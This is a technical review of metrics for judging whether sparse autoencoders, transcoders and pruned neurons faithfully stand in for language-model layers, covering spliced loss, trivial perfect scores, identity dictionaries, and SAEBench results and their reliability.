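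Zeroing the residual stream is a particularly generous baseline because it erases everything the earlier layers computed, leaving the model to do little more than guess. Zeroing one MLP layer's output removes only that layer's contribution. If doing so raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.4, a spliced loss of 3.3 would score 25%. Loss recovered is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper also gives the original and ablated losses, and scores for different parts of a model are not comparable.

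### Measuring the damage in training compute

Another weakness of loss recovered, shared by the plain increase in loss, is that it treats equal differences in loss as equally important. A language model's loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly later. Reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5 takes little computation, but reducing it from 2.0 to 1.5 may take many times the computation used to reach 2.0. These late improvements are small in loss but probably reflect much of what makes a strong model interesting to study, so an SAE could lose most of what is interesting and still score well.

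In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed evaluating a spliced model by the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. Their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, but the spliced model had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Few papers have adopted the measure. One that has is Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into thousands of simple pieces and then ran the model with some of the pieces switched off. The original loss was 2.71. They compared each altered model with the original's own training record, looking for the point at which the original had the same loss:

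| Version of the model | Loss | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the learned pieces active | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Unneeded pieces removed | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Unneeded pieces removed, by a stricter standard of need | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase in loss of 0.01 was equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training compute, and an increase of 0.13 was equivalent to losing almost three quarters. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that comparing models with this measure assumes that both were trained about equally efficiently. A tiny increase in loss would make a model look badly damaged if it had been trained long after further training stopped helping much.

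### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Ablation gives a worst-case baseline. To estimate how much an error of a given size should matter, Gurnee measured the distance from each activation $x$ to its reconstruction, then replaced $x$ with a random point at the same distance from $x$. If SAE errors were harmless leftovers, they should have changed the predictions no more than the random errors did.

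In tests on 2 million tokens, replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than replacing them with the random points did. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high for the reconstructions, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Shrinkage of the reconstructions did not explain the gap. Errors building up from token to token did not explain it either, because the KL divergence was still more than twice as high when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token.

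Gurnee took this result as a sign that SAEs make systematic errors and that lower reconstruction error might not make them more faithful. One reply to the post argued that the result is what we should expect from an SAE that has learned the model's real directions. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the directions that later layers read, so a small random error should have little effect. The SAE's errors would be concentrated along the model's real directions, where they would matter more. Gurnee thought the basic argument made sense but that the results varied too much for it to explain them fully, since many reconstructions did no more harm than random errors while many others did far more.

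Others suspected Gurnee's baseline, because its random errors favored no direction, unlike real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test with more realistic errors. Each error was the difference between two activations from unrelated texts, or between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. An earlier attempt had moved the original activation toward another one, which Lee and Heimersheim found unfair because partly erasing the original activation does extra harm.

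The new baselines' average KL divergence was much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of $L_0$ values. At other layers the match varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later summarized the reply as making the effect disappear, which is a little stronger than the results for individual layers support.

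The reply removes the reason to think SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it only modestly supports the SAE. If the SAE's errors do about as much damage as typical differences between activations, training has not kept those errors out of the directions the model relies on.

### Replacing every layer

So far, each test has replaced activations at one place. A researcher who traces a computation through a whole model needs proxies at many layers, and their errors interact. Suppose transcoders replace the MLP layers, and ignore attention for simplicity. Let $r$ be the residual stream that the original model would have before some layer, and let $e$ be the error already in the stream. After the transcoder has added its output, the error is

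$$e'=e+\underbrace{\mathrm{MLP}(r+e)-\mathrm{MLP}(r)}_{\text{the original layer's response to the error}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TC}(r+e)-\mathrm{MLP}(r+e)}_{\text{the transcoder's own error}} .$$

The error $e$ from earlier layers stays in the stream unless something cancels it. The original layer's response may shrink or amplify it. The transcoder also adds its own error, and its input is now unfamiliar because ordinary transcoder training uses only the undisturbed stream, where $e=0$. The combined error then carries into the next layer.

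The amplification can be severe even after a single splice. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, inserted SAE reconstructions at different depths of Llama-3-8B and measured how far the spliced run diverged from the original after each later layer. The divergence grew steeply within one or two layers of splices at layers 4 and 8, but started low and stayed nearly flat after splices at layers 24, 28 and 30. The late splices diverged less because their reconstructions were better and because later layers amplified the error less.

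The best-known figure for a language model with all its MLP layers replaced concerns the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the resulting model's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. This test keeps the original attention layers, so the 50% figure overstates how much of the model the features reproduce.

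Studies of individual prompts usually avoid this problem with a local replacement model, which keeps the original's attention patterns and normalization factors for that prompt and adds each transcoder's error back to its output. The result matches the original exactly even if the transcoders are bad, because the error terms supply whatever they missed. A high agreement score is therefore little evidence that the transcoders are good unless the error terms were left out.

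*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports 97.3% to 98.7% top-1 agreement for replacement models of four sizes of Qwen-3. Its circuit tracing uses local replacement models with error terms. If the agreement test also used error terms, the high scores were close to guaranteed. The prompts are narrow too, since in one of the three tasks the model only has to choose among four commands. So these scores are not evidence that transcoders have improved from 50% to 98%.

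Partial replacement can also make a reconstruction look better than it is. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested image classifiers with 12 MLP layers. These models divide an image into patches, each with its own activation vector, and collect the information in an extra summary token. Replacing all 12 MLP layers for the summary token alone left accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing the last two layers for every token also did little harm, but replacing early layers for the patches caused errors to accumulate. In the summary-token test, the patches probably still supplied clean information through attention, so most of the original computation was still running.

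### A guarantee for unseen text

A splice test covers only the text in the sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal extend it to new text of the same kind with a mathematical bound. Let $R(M)$ be the original model's average loss over all such text. First they collect a pool of features by running the SAE on a separate set of texts. Let $R(h)$ be the average loss of a spliced model that may use only the features in this pool. Then

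$$R(M)\le R(h)+\varepsilon+\Delta\,\eta .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the spliced model with no limit on its features, $\eta$ is the probability that a new text requires a feature outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. The original's loss exceeds the unrestricted spliced model's by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Restricting the features changes nothing unless a text requires one from outside the pool, in which case the loss changes by at most $\Delta$. The final certificate replaces each quantity with its measured value and adds a margin for sampling error. This margin shrinks as the number of test passages grows.

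The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the test passages are independent draws from the same source as the future text. The researcher must fix the model, the SAE and the feature pool before drawing the passages. Losses must also have an upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mixed every prediction equally with a uniform guess. They used 32-token passages of English web text and counted a bound as informative if it was lower than the loss from uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. The original model's measured loss was about 5.3 bits.

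| Llama-3-8B layer | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence (bits) | Spliced loss (bits) | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.05 | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 7.70 | 12.13 | 19.32 |
| 20 | 36.2% | 3.87 | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 3.06 | 7.84 | 10.55 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 1.11 | 6.21 | 7.17 |

The last three layers in the table pass, and the first two would fail however much test data the researchers collected. But passing doesn't require a close match to the original model. At layer 20, the spliced model disagrees with the original about the most likely token nearly two-thirds of the time. The bound also depends on how much text is used to choose the feature pool. With eight times as much text, the layer 30 bound for 10,000 test passages fell from 12.05 to 7.92 bits, although the spliced model's loss hardly changed.

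Bounding the original model's loss does not require an SAE, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that measuring the loss directly gave a much tighter bound of 5.50 bits at layer 30's sample size. Their certificate is more useful for its parts, which distinguish a poor reconstruction from a feature pool that is too small. The very poor results at early layers may not be typical of SAEs, because the researchers applied the same TopK rule to every SAE, regardless of the rule it was trained with, and because the bound varied little with depth in GPT-2 small.

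### Training on the model's output

If the model's predictions are what matter, the SAE can be trained to preserve them. An end-to-end SAE learns by minimizing the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions instead of the reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and it preserves more of the model's performance at the same $L_0$. But the later layers of a language model can produce the same output from many different activations, so an end-to-end SAE might produce an activation that is unlike the original and leads to the same output through different computations. For this reason, Braun and colleagues preferred the variant mentioned earlier, which also preserves the later activations.

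Lee and Heimersheim's measurements fit this worry. End-to-end SAEs generally had large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. When the researchers scaled these errors up or down, the model's predictions barely changed until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed abruptly. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. The errors of ordinary SAEs behaved much more like realistic random ones. End-to-end training apparently steers the errors into directions where the model tolerates large ones, which keeps the KL divergence low without bringing the reconstruction closer to the original. The end-to-end features were no more influential than those of ordinary SAEs, though comparing the two at equal $L_0$ may be unfair.

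Bushnaq and colleagues tested the worry more directly, using transcoders for all four MLP layers of their model. They trained each set of transcoders to preserve the model's predictions under one of three conditions. In the first, they replaced one layer at a time. In the second, they replaced all four layers, but each transcoder read the residual stream from an undisturbed run of the original model. In the third, they again replaced all four, and each transcoder read a stream containing the errors of the earlier ones. A transcoder that had learned to compute what its MLP layer computes should do about equally well in all three.

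| Training condition | Increase in loss, same condition | Increase in loss, different condition |
|---|---|---|
| One layer replaced at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |
| All replaced, undisturbed inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (inputs with errors) |
| All replaced, inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (undisturbed inputs) |

Four times the single-layer figures for the transcoders trained one at a time would be 0.52 to 0.76, so their combined damage was roughly the sum of their separate effects or somewhat more. But the jointly trained sets raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 outside the condition they were trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. Unfamiliar inputs cannot be the main reason for the increase, because the transcoders trained one at a time had also seen only undisturbed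 inputs, and their loss rose by less than 1.

The researchers' own method, which keeps pieces of the original weights, gave an increase of 0.32 to 0.42 in all three conditions. The best transcoders did better in the condition they were trained for. The model is small, and the researchers are promoting their method as an alternative to transcoders, but the gaps are too large for tuning to explain.

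Training on the model's predictions also seems to constrain the choice of features less. The same team trained transcoders from different random starting points and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction error and 0.44 for those trained on the model's predictions.

Proxies do not necessarily compensate for each other's errors, and partial replacement can help detect whether they do. If proxies rely on each other to cancel errors, using only some of them should do more harm than using all of them. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applied this check to transcoders that make a base model imitate a reasoning model. For both model sizes tested, the KL divergence was always lower with some layers replaced than with all of them replaced. This is evidence against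 the strongest form of compensation, though some errors could still cancel.

### What a good result supports

If the model predicts a text almost as well with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, the reconstruction contains most of what the later layers needed for that text. A bad result is harder to interpret, because the SAE may have left out something the model uses or produced a vector so unlike a normal activation that later layers mishandle it.

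Even a good result is an average over tokens. An increase in loss of 0.3 could mean a slight increase on every token, or an increase of 10 on 3% of them and none on the rest. Gurnee found uneven damage at individual tokens, which suggests that researchers should look at the distribution, particularly if they study rare behaviour, because a failure on one unusual kind of text would hardly affect the average.

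Like explained variance, the test scores the reconstruction as a whole, not individual features. It also does not establish mechanistic faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction of behaviour necessary but not sufficient for that. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which the transcoder gives the right answers in one step, while the original takes several.

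## Why an unmodified component scores perfectly

Ye and colleagues tested language models' own MLP layers with a benchmark designed for SAEs. One of its measures is explained variance. These are the scores for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Component tested | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| SAE | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 0.637 |
| Original MLP layer | 1.000 |
| MLP layer with random weights | 1.000 |

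In the bottom row, a layer with random weights scores as well as the trained one, even though it has learned nothing. The neurons' high score therefore doesn't show that they describe the layer better than learned features do.

The benchmark expects an encoder and a decoder, so Ye and colleagues split the layer in two. The "encoder" runs the layer from its input to its neuron activations, and the "decoder" runs it from those activations to its output. The benchmark then compares this output with the output of the same layer in the running model, which is the same vector. It likewise compares the random layer's output with itself, not with the trained layer's output. The score of 1.000 is therefore perfect "by definition", as Ye and colleagues say, and carries no information about the neurons. A lower score would have revealed a bug in the software.

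### Comparing the original with itself

The same thing happens with any measure of distance from the original. Let $f$ be the original component, $g$ a possible replacement, and $D(g,f)$ a measure of how much the two disagree, which is never negative and is zero when they are identical. Then

$$D(f,f)=0\le D(g,f)\quad\text{for every } g.$$

This is true for any $f$, whether the layer is random or trained. Such agreement is a trivial match, meaning that it holds by construction because the object being tested is the original or contains an unmodified part of it.

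| Measure | What it compares with the original | Unmodified layer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The layer's output | 1 |
| KL divergence | The model's next-token probabilities | 0 |
| Loss recovered | The model's average loss | 1 |
| Replacement score | The share of influence on the prediction that does not come from reconstruction errors | 1 |
| Jacobian similarity | The output's response to small changes in the input | 1 |

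Loss recovered is not strictly a distance, since a splice could lower the loss below the original model's and score above 1, but the unmodified layer still scores exactly 1.

Ameisen and colleagues introduced the replacement score for graphs that show how input tokens, features and reconstruction errors influence a prediction. The score is the share of the influence that traces back to the input tokens rather than the errors. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a complete MLP layer scores 1 because it has no reconstruction errors. Jacobian similarity compares two components' matrices of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate. It treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine between them. It can therefore distinguish components that give the same output for an input but respond differently when the input changes. An unmodified component still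 scores 1, because its Jacobian is identical to the original's.

Some measures are not fixed in this way because they examine the units one by one or in small groups:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a handful of units to detect a labelled property, such as positive sentiment.
- Tests of feature absorption check whether the main feature for a concept fails on some examples while more specific features take over.
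- Automated interpretability has a language model describe a unit from examples and then predict where else it activates.

None of these metrics compares an output with the original's, so a trained layer and a random one can get different scores. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the trained layer scored 0.710 on automated interpretability and the random one scored 0.679.

An unmodified component's perfect score can still serve as a ceiling. Wang and colleagues divide each SAE's explained variance by that of a reference. For ordinary reconstruction, dividing by an exact copy's score of 1 changes nothing. They also trained SAEs to predict the activations of a neighbouring passage, where copying the input gives the wrong answer. For that task, the reference is a dense network trained to make the same prediction. Its score depends on how predictable the neighbouring passage is, so dividing by it distinguishes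 a poor SAE from a hard task.

### The identity dictionary

Ye and colleagues write that the original layer can reach a perfect explained variance and SAEs cannot. That is true only of SAEs that have to be sparse. Any vector $x$ satisfies

$$x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where the first term holds the positive coordinates and the second holds the sizes of the negative ones. If $x$ has $n$ coordinates, an SAE with $2n$ features can compute the right-hand side. Its biases are zero, and its weights are

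$$W_{\mathrm{enc}}=\begin{pmatrix} I\\ -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\mathrm{dec}}=\begin{pmatrix} I & -I\end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For $x=(3,-2)$, the four activations are 3, 0, 0 and 2, and the decoder returns $3\,(1,0)+2\,(0,-1)=(3,-2)$. The reconstruction is exact on every text, and the SAE needs no training.

Image-recognition researchers have long used the same pair of functions to avoid losing information. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) includes a method for rebuilding images from the paired activations. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) traces the idea to the observation that filters in the early layers of convolutional networks tend to form pairs with opposite phases.

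This dictionary reveals nothing about $x$, because its features are just the coordinates of $x$ with their signs separated. Nor is it the only one. Let $Q$ be any rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q=I$. An SAE that rotates the vector, splits it into positive and negative parts and rotates the result back is also exact:

$$Q^\top\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-Qx)\big]=Q^\top Qx=x.$$

Each rotation gives a different set of feature directions, so infinitely many dictionaries score perfectly. A researcher could choose $Q$ at random and get the same score, so explained variance gives no reason to prefer meaningful directions to random ones.

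These dictionaries differ in sparsity. For $x=(3,4)$, the unrotated dictionary uses two active features with a total activation of 7, while a dictionary with one direction along $x$ uses a single feature with an activation of 5. Both reconstruct $x$ exactly, but an $L_0$ limit or an L1 penalty favours the second.

The SAE in the table above has enough features to copy its input. The output of Gemma-2-2B's MLP layer has 2,304 coordinates, and an identity dictionary needs two features for each, or 4,608 in total. The SAE has roughly 16,000. But in an identity dictionary, one feature of each pair is active unless the coordinate is exactly zero, so $L_0$ is about 2,304, compared with about 100 for the SAE.

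Similarly, an MLP layer that uses plain ReLU is itself a transcoder with no limit on sparsity. A transcoder with at least as many features as the layer has neurons can copy the layer's weights, using each neuron's key as an encoder direction and its output vector as a decoder direction. A ReLU transcoder cannot copy a gated layer exactly, because a gated neuron multiplies two functions of the input.

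### Scores at a fixed budget

Explained variance is therefore informative only alongside a limit on the number of active units. The table below also gives the number of active units for Gemma-2-2B. The last row shows the original layer with all but its ten most active neurons set to zero on each token.

| Description of the layer's output | Units available | Active per token | Explained variance |
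|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 9,216 | Up to 9,216 | 1.000 |
| Identity dictionary | 4,608 | About 2,304 | 1.000 |
| SAE | About 16,000 | About 100 | 0.699 |
| Transcoder | 16,384 | 89 | 0.637 |
| Original layer, top 10 neurons | 9,216 | 10 | 0.160 |

The identity dictionary uses as many numbers as the output vector contains, and the original layer can use four times as many, so neither of these perfect descriptions is a summary.

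*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a more general budget. It treats an SAE's active features as a message from which a receiver rebuilds the activation vector, and counts shorter messages as better. The message must identify the active features and give their strengths. Identifying 100 features out of 16,384 takes about 875 bits, and giving their strengths at eight bits each takes another 800. Sending all 2,304 coordinates of the activation vector at the same precision takes 18,432 bits. Identifying 100 features out of a million would take about 1,470 bits, so two SAEs with the same $L_0$ do not have quite the same budget if one dictionary is much larger.

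When the original layer is limited to ten neurons, it is no longer guaranteed a perfect score. It scored 0.160 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.238 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAE scored 0.594. In seven Pythia models of different sizes, keeping only the most active neurons gave scores between 0.047 and 0.277, with no steady trend across sizes.

These scores depend on what the layer has learned. A layer of 9,216 neurons could instead have output vectors of equal length and activations drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Keeping the ten largest activations on each token would then explain only a little over 1% of the variance. The trained layer concentrates far more of its output in a few neurons. A random layer cut to ten neurons would be a better baseline than this idealized one, but the random layer that Ye and colleagues tested kept all its neurons.

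The SAE had about ten times as many active features as there were active neurons, so the gap between 0.160 and 0.699 does not show that neurons are worse units than features.

Keeping only a small number of neurons can even make the original layer less accurate than a constant guess. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an FVU above 1, meaning negative explained variance, when they kept only the most active neurons. This can happen when thousands of weakly active neurons together add nearly the same vector on every token. The mean output includes that vector, but the pruned layer's output does not.

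Pruning also leaves part of the trivial match in place. A layer's Jacobian is a sum of matrices, one per neuron, and the pruned layer keeps some of them unchanged. Let $J$ be the whole sum and $J_S$ the part that remains. If the matrices are at right angles to one another, then

$$\cos(J_S,J)=\frac{\lVert J_S\rVert}{\lVert J\rVert},$$

so keeping 9% of the squared length already gives a similarity of 0.3. A transcoder has to learn every one of its terms. Comparing the top neurons with an equal number of random neurons from the same layer would show how much of the similarity comes from choosing the right ones.

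### When a proxy contains part of the original

Proxies can get part of their scores from the original too. A simple check is to switch off everything the proxy has learned, keep whatever it copies, and score what remains. This gives a floor. If a perfect score is 1, the proxy's own contribution is

$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}} .$$

The most extreme case is the error term, which makes a local replacement model match the original exactly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the same with SAEs, inserting one after each layer and holding fixed the errors $e=x-\hat{x}$ from the unaltered prompt. An SAE that always returned zero would do equally well, because $e$ would then be the whole activation. The lowest possible score is therefore 1, so the match measures nothing about the SAE.

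Error terms are still useful because they make the output match the original model's before a researcher changes a feature. If the output then changes, the feature must be responsible. But the initial match should not count as evidence for the SAE. Researchers should report the score without the error terms and the size of those terms. For Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoders, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5% in an 18-layer model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

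The replacement score helps here because it penalizes the proxy for influence from the errors. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. On the scrambled words, their graph showed almost nothing but error, so they could not trace the source of the refusal.

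Copied attention patterns are harder to judge. They specify how much each token draws from each earlier token, so the score measures whether the proxies supply the right content when the original model's attention patterns determine where that content goes.

Some tasks depend mostly on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model completes the name by attending to the earlier "Sally", which it finds because "Aunt" came before it. Because the attention pattern is copied, the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the predicted "Sally". Their graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended likewise omits how the model recognized the correct answer.

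The natural floor for such a test would keep the original attention patterns and set every MLP layer's output to its average. Researchers can also let the model with proxies compute its own attention patterns, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they measured 50% agreement with the original. They used only prompts that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Arora and colleagues copy attention only while searching for important units, then run their final tests on the original model with attention working normally.

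Researchers often also copy normalization factors, the numbers a model divides the residual stream by to keep its scale steady. This usually helps the proxy because it stops an error in one direction from rescaling all the others, but it can also hurt. If every coordinate of the stream were 10% too small, ordinary normalization would correct the error almost completely, while copied factors would leave it in place.

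When an SAE restores the first principal component from the original activation, as Delisle and Tan recommend, the floor is that component's share of the variance. For GPT-2, the floor is about 97% and the formula above puts the SAE's contribution at 86%, which agrees with the 13.7% error they measured outside the first component. They also count the copied number toward the budget. With 63 features plus the copied component, the SAEs kept 68% to 80% of the improvement in three models and 99.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so only a minority of the gain came from having an extra number.

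### Two readings of a perfect score

The neurons' perfect score can still count in their favour. A proxy's score applies only to the text in the test, but the neurons account exactly for the layer's output on any text, including the scrambled request on which the transcoder failed. A finding about a neuron is also a finding about the model, so researchers don't need to show that a proxy represents the model accurately. Arora and colleagues consider neurons the more faithful units because learned features leave error terms that nobody can interpret. Ye and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor. They see several advantages in using neurons if neurons and features are about equally easy to interpret, since neurons need no extra training and avoid the risk of a proxy introducing features the model lacks.

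On the other reading, the perfect score is uninformative because it measures only fidelity, and by that standard the best explanation of a language model would be a copy of its weights. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons are polysemantic, so describing a layer exactly in terms of its neurons doesn't make it easier to understand.

The first reading is right about the remainder but overstates the practical advantage of neurons, because nobody reads thousands of activations for every token. A researcher who looks at only the top ten neurons in Gemma-2-2B's middle layer leaves out 84% of the variance, so neurons have an error term too. But this error consists of known parts. Each omitted neuron has an activation and an output vector, so a researcher who suspects that something is missing can add neurons until the account is complete. An SAE's error is a single vector that isn't divided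 into known parts, and adding more of the SAE's features is not guaranteed to remove it.

This advantage matters most if a small number of neurons is already informative. If a hundred neurons are much less informative than a hundred features, being able to add thousands more neurons does little to help someone understand the layer.

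## Comparing learned features with neurons at equal sparsity

A layer's full set of neurons gets a perfect score automatically, so pruning the layer to its most active neurons allows a comparison with learned features on equal terms. The pruned neurons' score depends partly on the pruning method and the metric.

### Pruning the layer fairly

A researcher can prune neurons by size or by rank. Ameisen and colleagues pruned by size, setting every activation below a chosen cutoff to zero. TopK prunes by rank, keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations. The choice matters when activations grow with depth. In Qwen 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the smallest activation to survive TopK was about ten times larger in late layers than in early ones. A single cutoff for the whole model would either zero nearly all the neurons in the early layers or leave too many active in the late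 ones.

Gated layers also need a decision about negative activations. Let $g=w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u=w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ be the two projections that such a neuron multiplies. The nonlinearity hardly changes large positive values of $g$, so when the neuron is strongly active, its activation is close to

$$g\,u=\tfrac14\Big[\big((w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2-\big((w_{\text{up}}-w_{\text{gate}})\cdot x\big)^2\Big].$$

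Because $g$ is nearly always positive at such times, the activation is large and positive when $x$ points along $w_{\text{up}}+w_{\text{gate}}$, and large and negative when $x$ points along $w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}$. These directions are roughly perpendicular, so the same neuron can respond to two unrelated things. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong activations are positive about as often as they are negative, and they treat each neuron as two units with opposite output vectors. Labeling the two units together makes the neuron look more polysemantic than either unit is. Keeping only activations above a positive cutoff discards about half of the neuron's strong responses.

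Ranking by activation alone might also underrate neurons with long output vectors. When Ye and colleagues multiplied each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector before ranking, most scores barely changed.

Neurons and learned features can have the same $L_0$ but differ in the total number of units. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neurons after the split by sign, while a typical public transcoder for it has 262,144 features. Specifying which 64 units are active takes about 620 bits for the neurons and 856 for the transcoder, so the transcoder can convey more at the same $L_0$.

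### Benchmark scores

Most comparisons use SAEBench, a suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, built because reconstruction and sparsity alone do not establish that features are useful. Apart from explained variance, which the full layer wins by definition, the measures that matter here are absorption, sparse probing, automated interpretability and four that remove or edit units. On these four, a higher score is better:

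| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes units tied to gender, for example, from a biased classifier of professions and measures how much bias goes away |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes units tied to one class and compares the harm to that class's classifier with the harm to others |
| RAVEL cause | Edits units to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and counts successes |
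| RAVEL isolation | Counts how often the same edits leave other facts alone, such as the language of Paris |

Ye and colleagues ran the benchmark on every layer of five models (GPT-2, Pythia-70M, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2), using public SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. They found public transcoders for only Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2. The scores for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B are typical:

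| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 |
| SCR, 20 units removed | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 |

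Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and learned features are about equally interpretable, with a small advantage for SAEs in some respects. They note that the gaps are usually much smaller than the error margins, which are as wide as 0.16 for sparse probing. But those margins mostly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, and every method was tested on the same datasets. The relevant margin is the one for the difference between two methods on the same dataset, which can be far smaller.

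The comparison is also not at equal sparsity. The SAE had about 100 active features per token and the transcoder 89, compared with 10 neurons. When Ye's team kept more neurons, the probing score rose and the automated interpretability score fell. Keeping 89 neurons would probably have moved the probing score from 0.768 towards 0.827 and the interpretability score from 0.772 towards 0.710. So the near tie on automated interpretability seems to depend on the neurons being much sparser than the features.

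The neurons' absorption score is not much of an advantage either. A layer with random weights scored 0.007, which is also far better than the SAE. The test detects absorption only when a single specific unit takes over most of the main unit's function, so it will probably find none when the information is spread over many units.

### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the SAEBench evaluations. He began by scoring one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. Since the SAE never changed, all the variation was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about

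$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt2\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. He also shuffled the decoder directions of a similar SAE, so that each feature kept its activations but wrote the wrong vector. That SAE is useless for reconstruction, and a good overall measure should penalize it.

| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Score of the intact SAE | Score with a shuffled decoder |
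|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 5 units | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 units | 0.008 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 units removed | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL, cause and isolation combined | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Probing and automated interpretability do not evaluate the decoder. For neurons, this means they test when a neuron activates but not whether its output vector makes sense.

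SCR does depend on the decoder, but Chanin found worse problems with it. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features and added a perfect SAE that used the true features. With 10 units removed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones on SCR. With 50 or more removed, SAEs that had recovered the true directions more accurately tended to score lower. TPP also failed, because its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer when 50 or more units were removed. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

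This undermines the SAE's largest advantage in Ye's table, an SCR score of 0.170 against 0.045 for the top ten neurons. The gap is too large to be noise, but it may not reflect better features. Ye and colleagues had already warned that SCR and TPP vary greatly with the number of units removed.

The audit also weakens the case that neurons and features are equal. Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, training each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those were reconstruction scores. If a test often fails to detect differences between SAEs, similar scores for SAEs and neurons are poor evidence that the two are equally good. On automated interpretability, for example, the top ten neurons scored 0.010 below the SAE in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is within the noise. The full Gemma layer scored 0.072 below the SAE,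 a difference too large to attribute to noise.

RAVEL is reliable in Chanin's tests but uninformative in Ye's. At most about 1% of Ye's edits changed the intended fact, and an edit that changes nothing also leaves every other fact alone, so high isolation was nearly guaranteed. The residual-stream SAE that Chanin rescored had a cause score of 0.676. Ye edited the output of one MLP layer, which may be too weak an intervention for this test.

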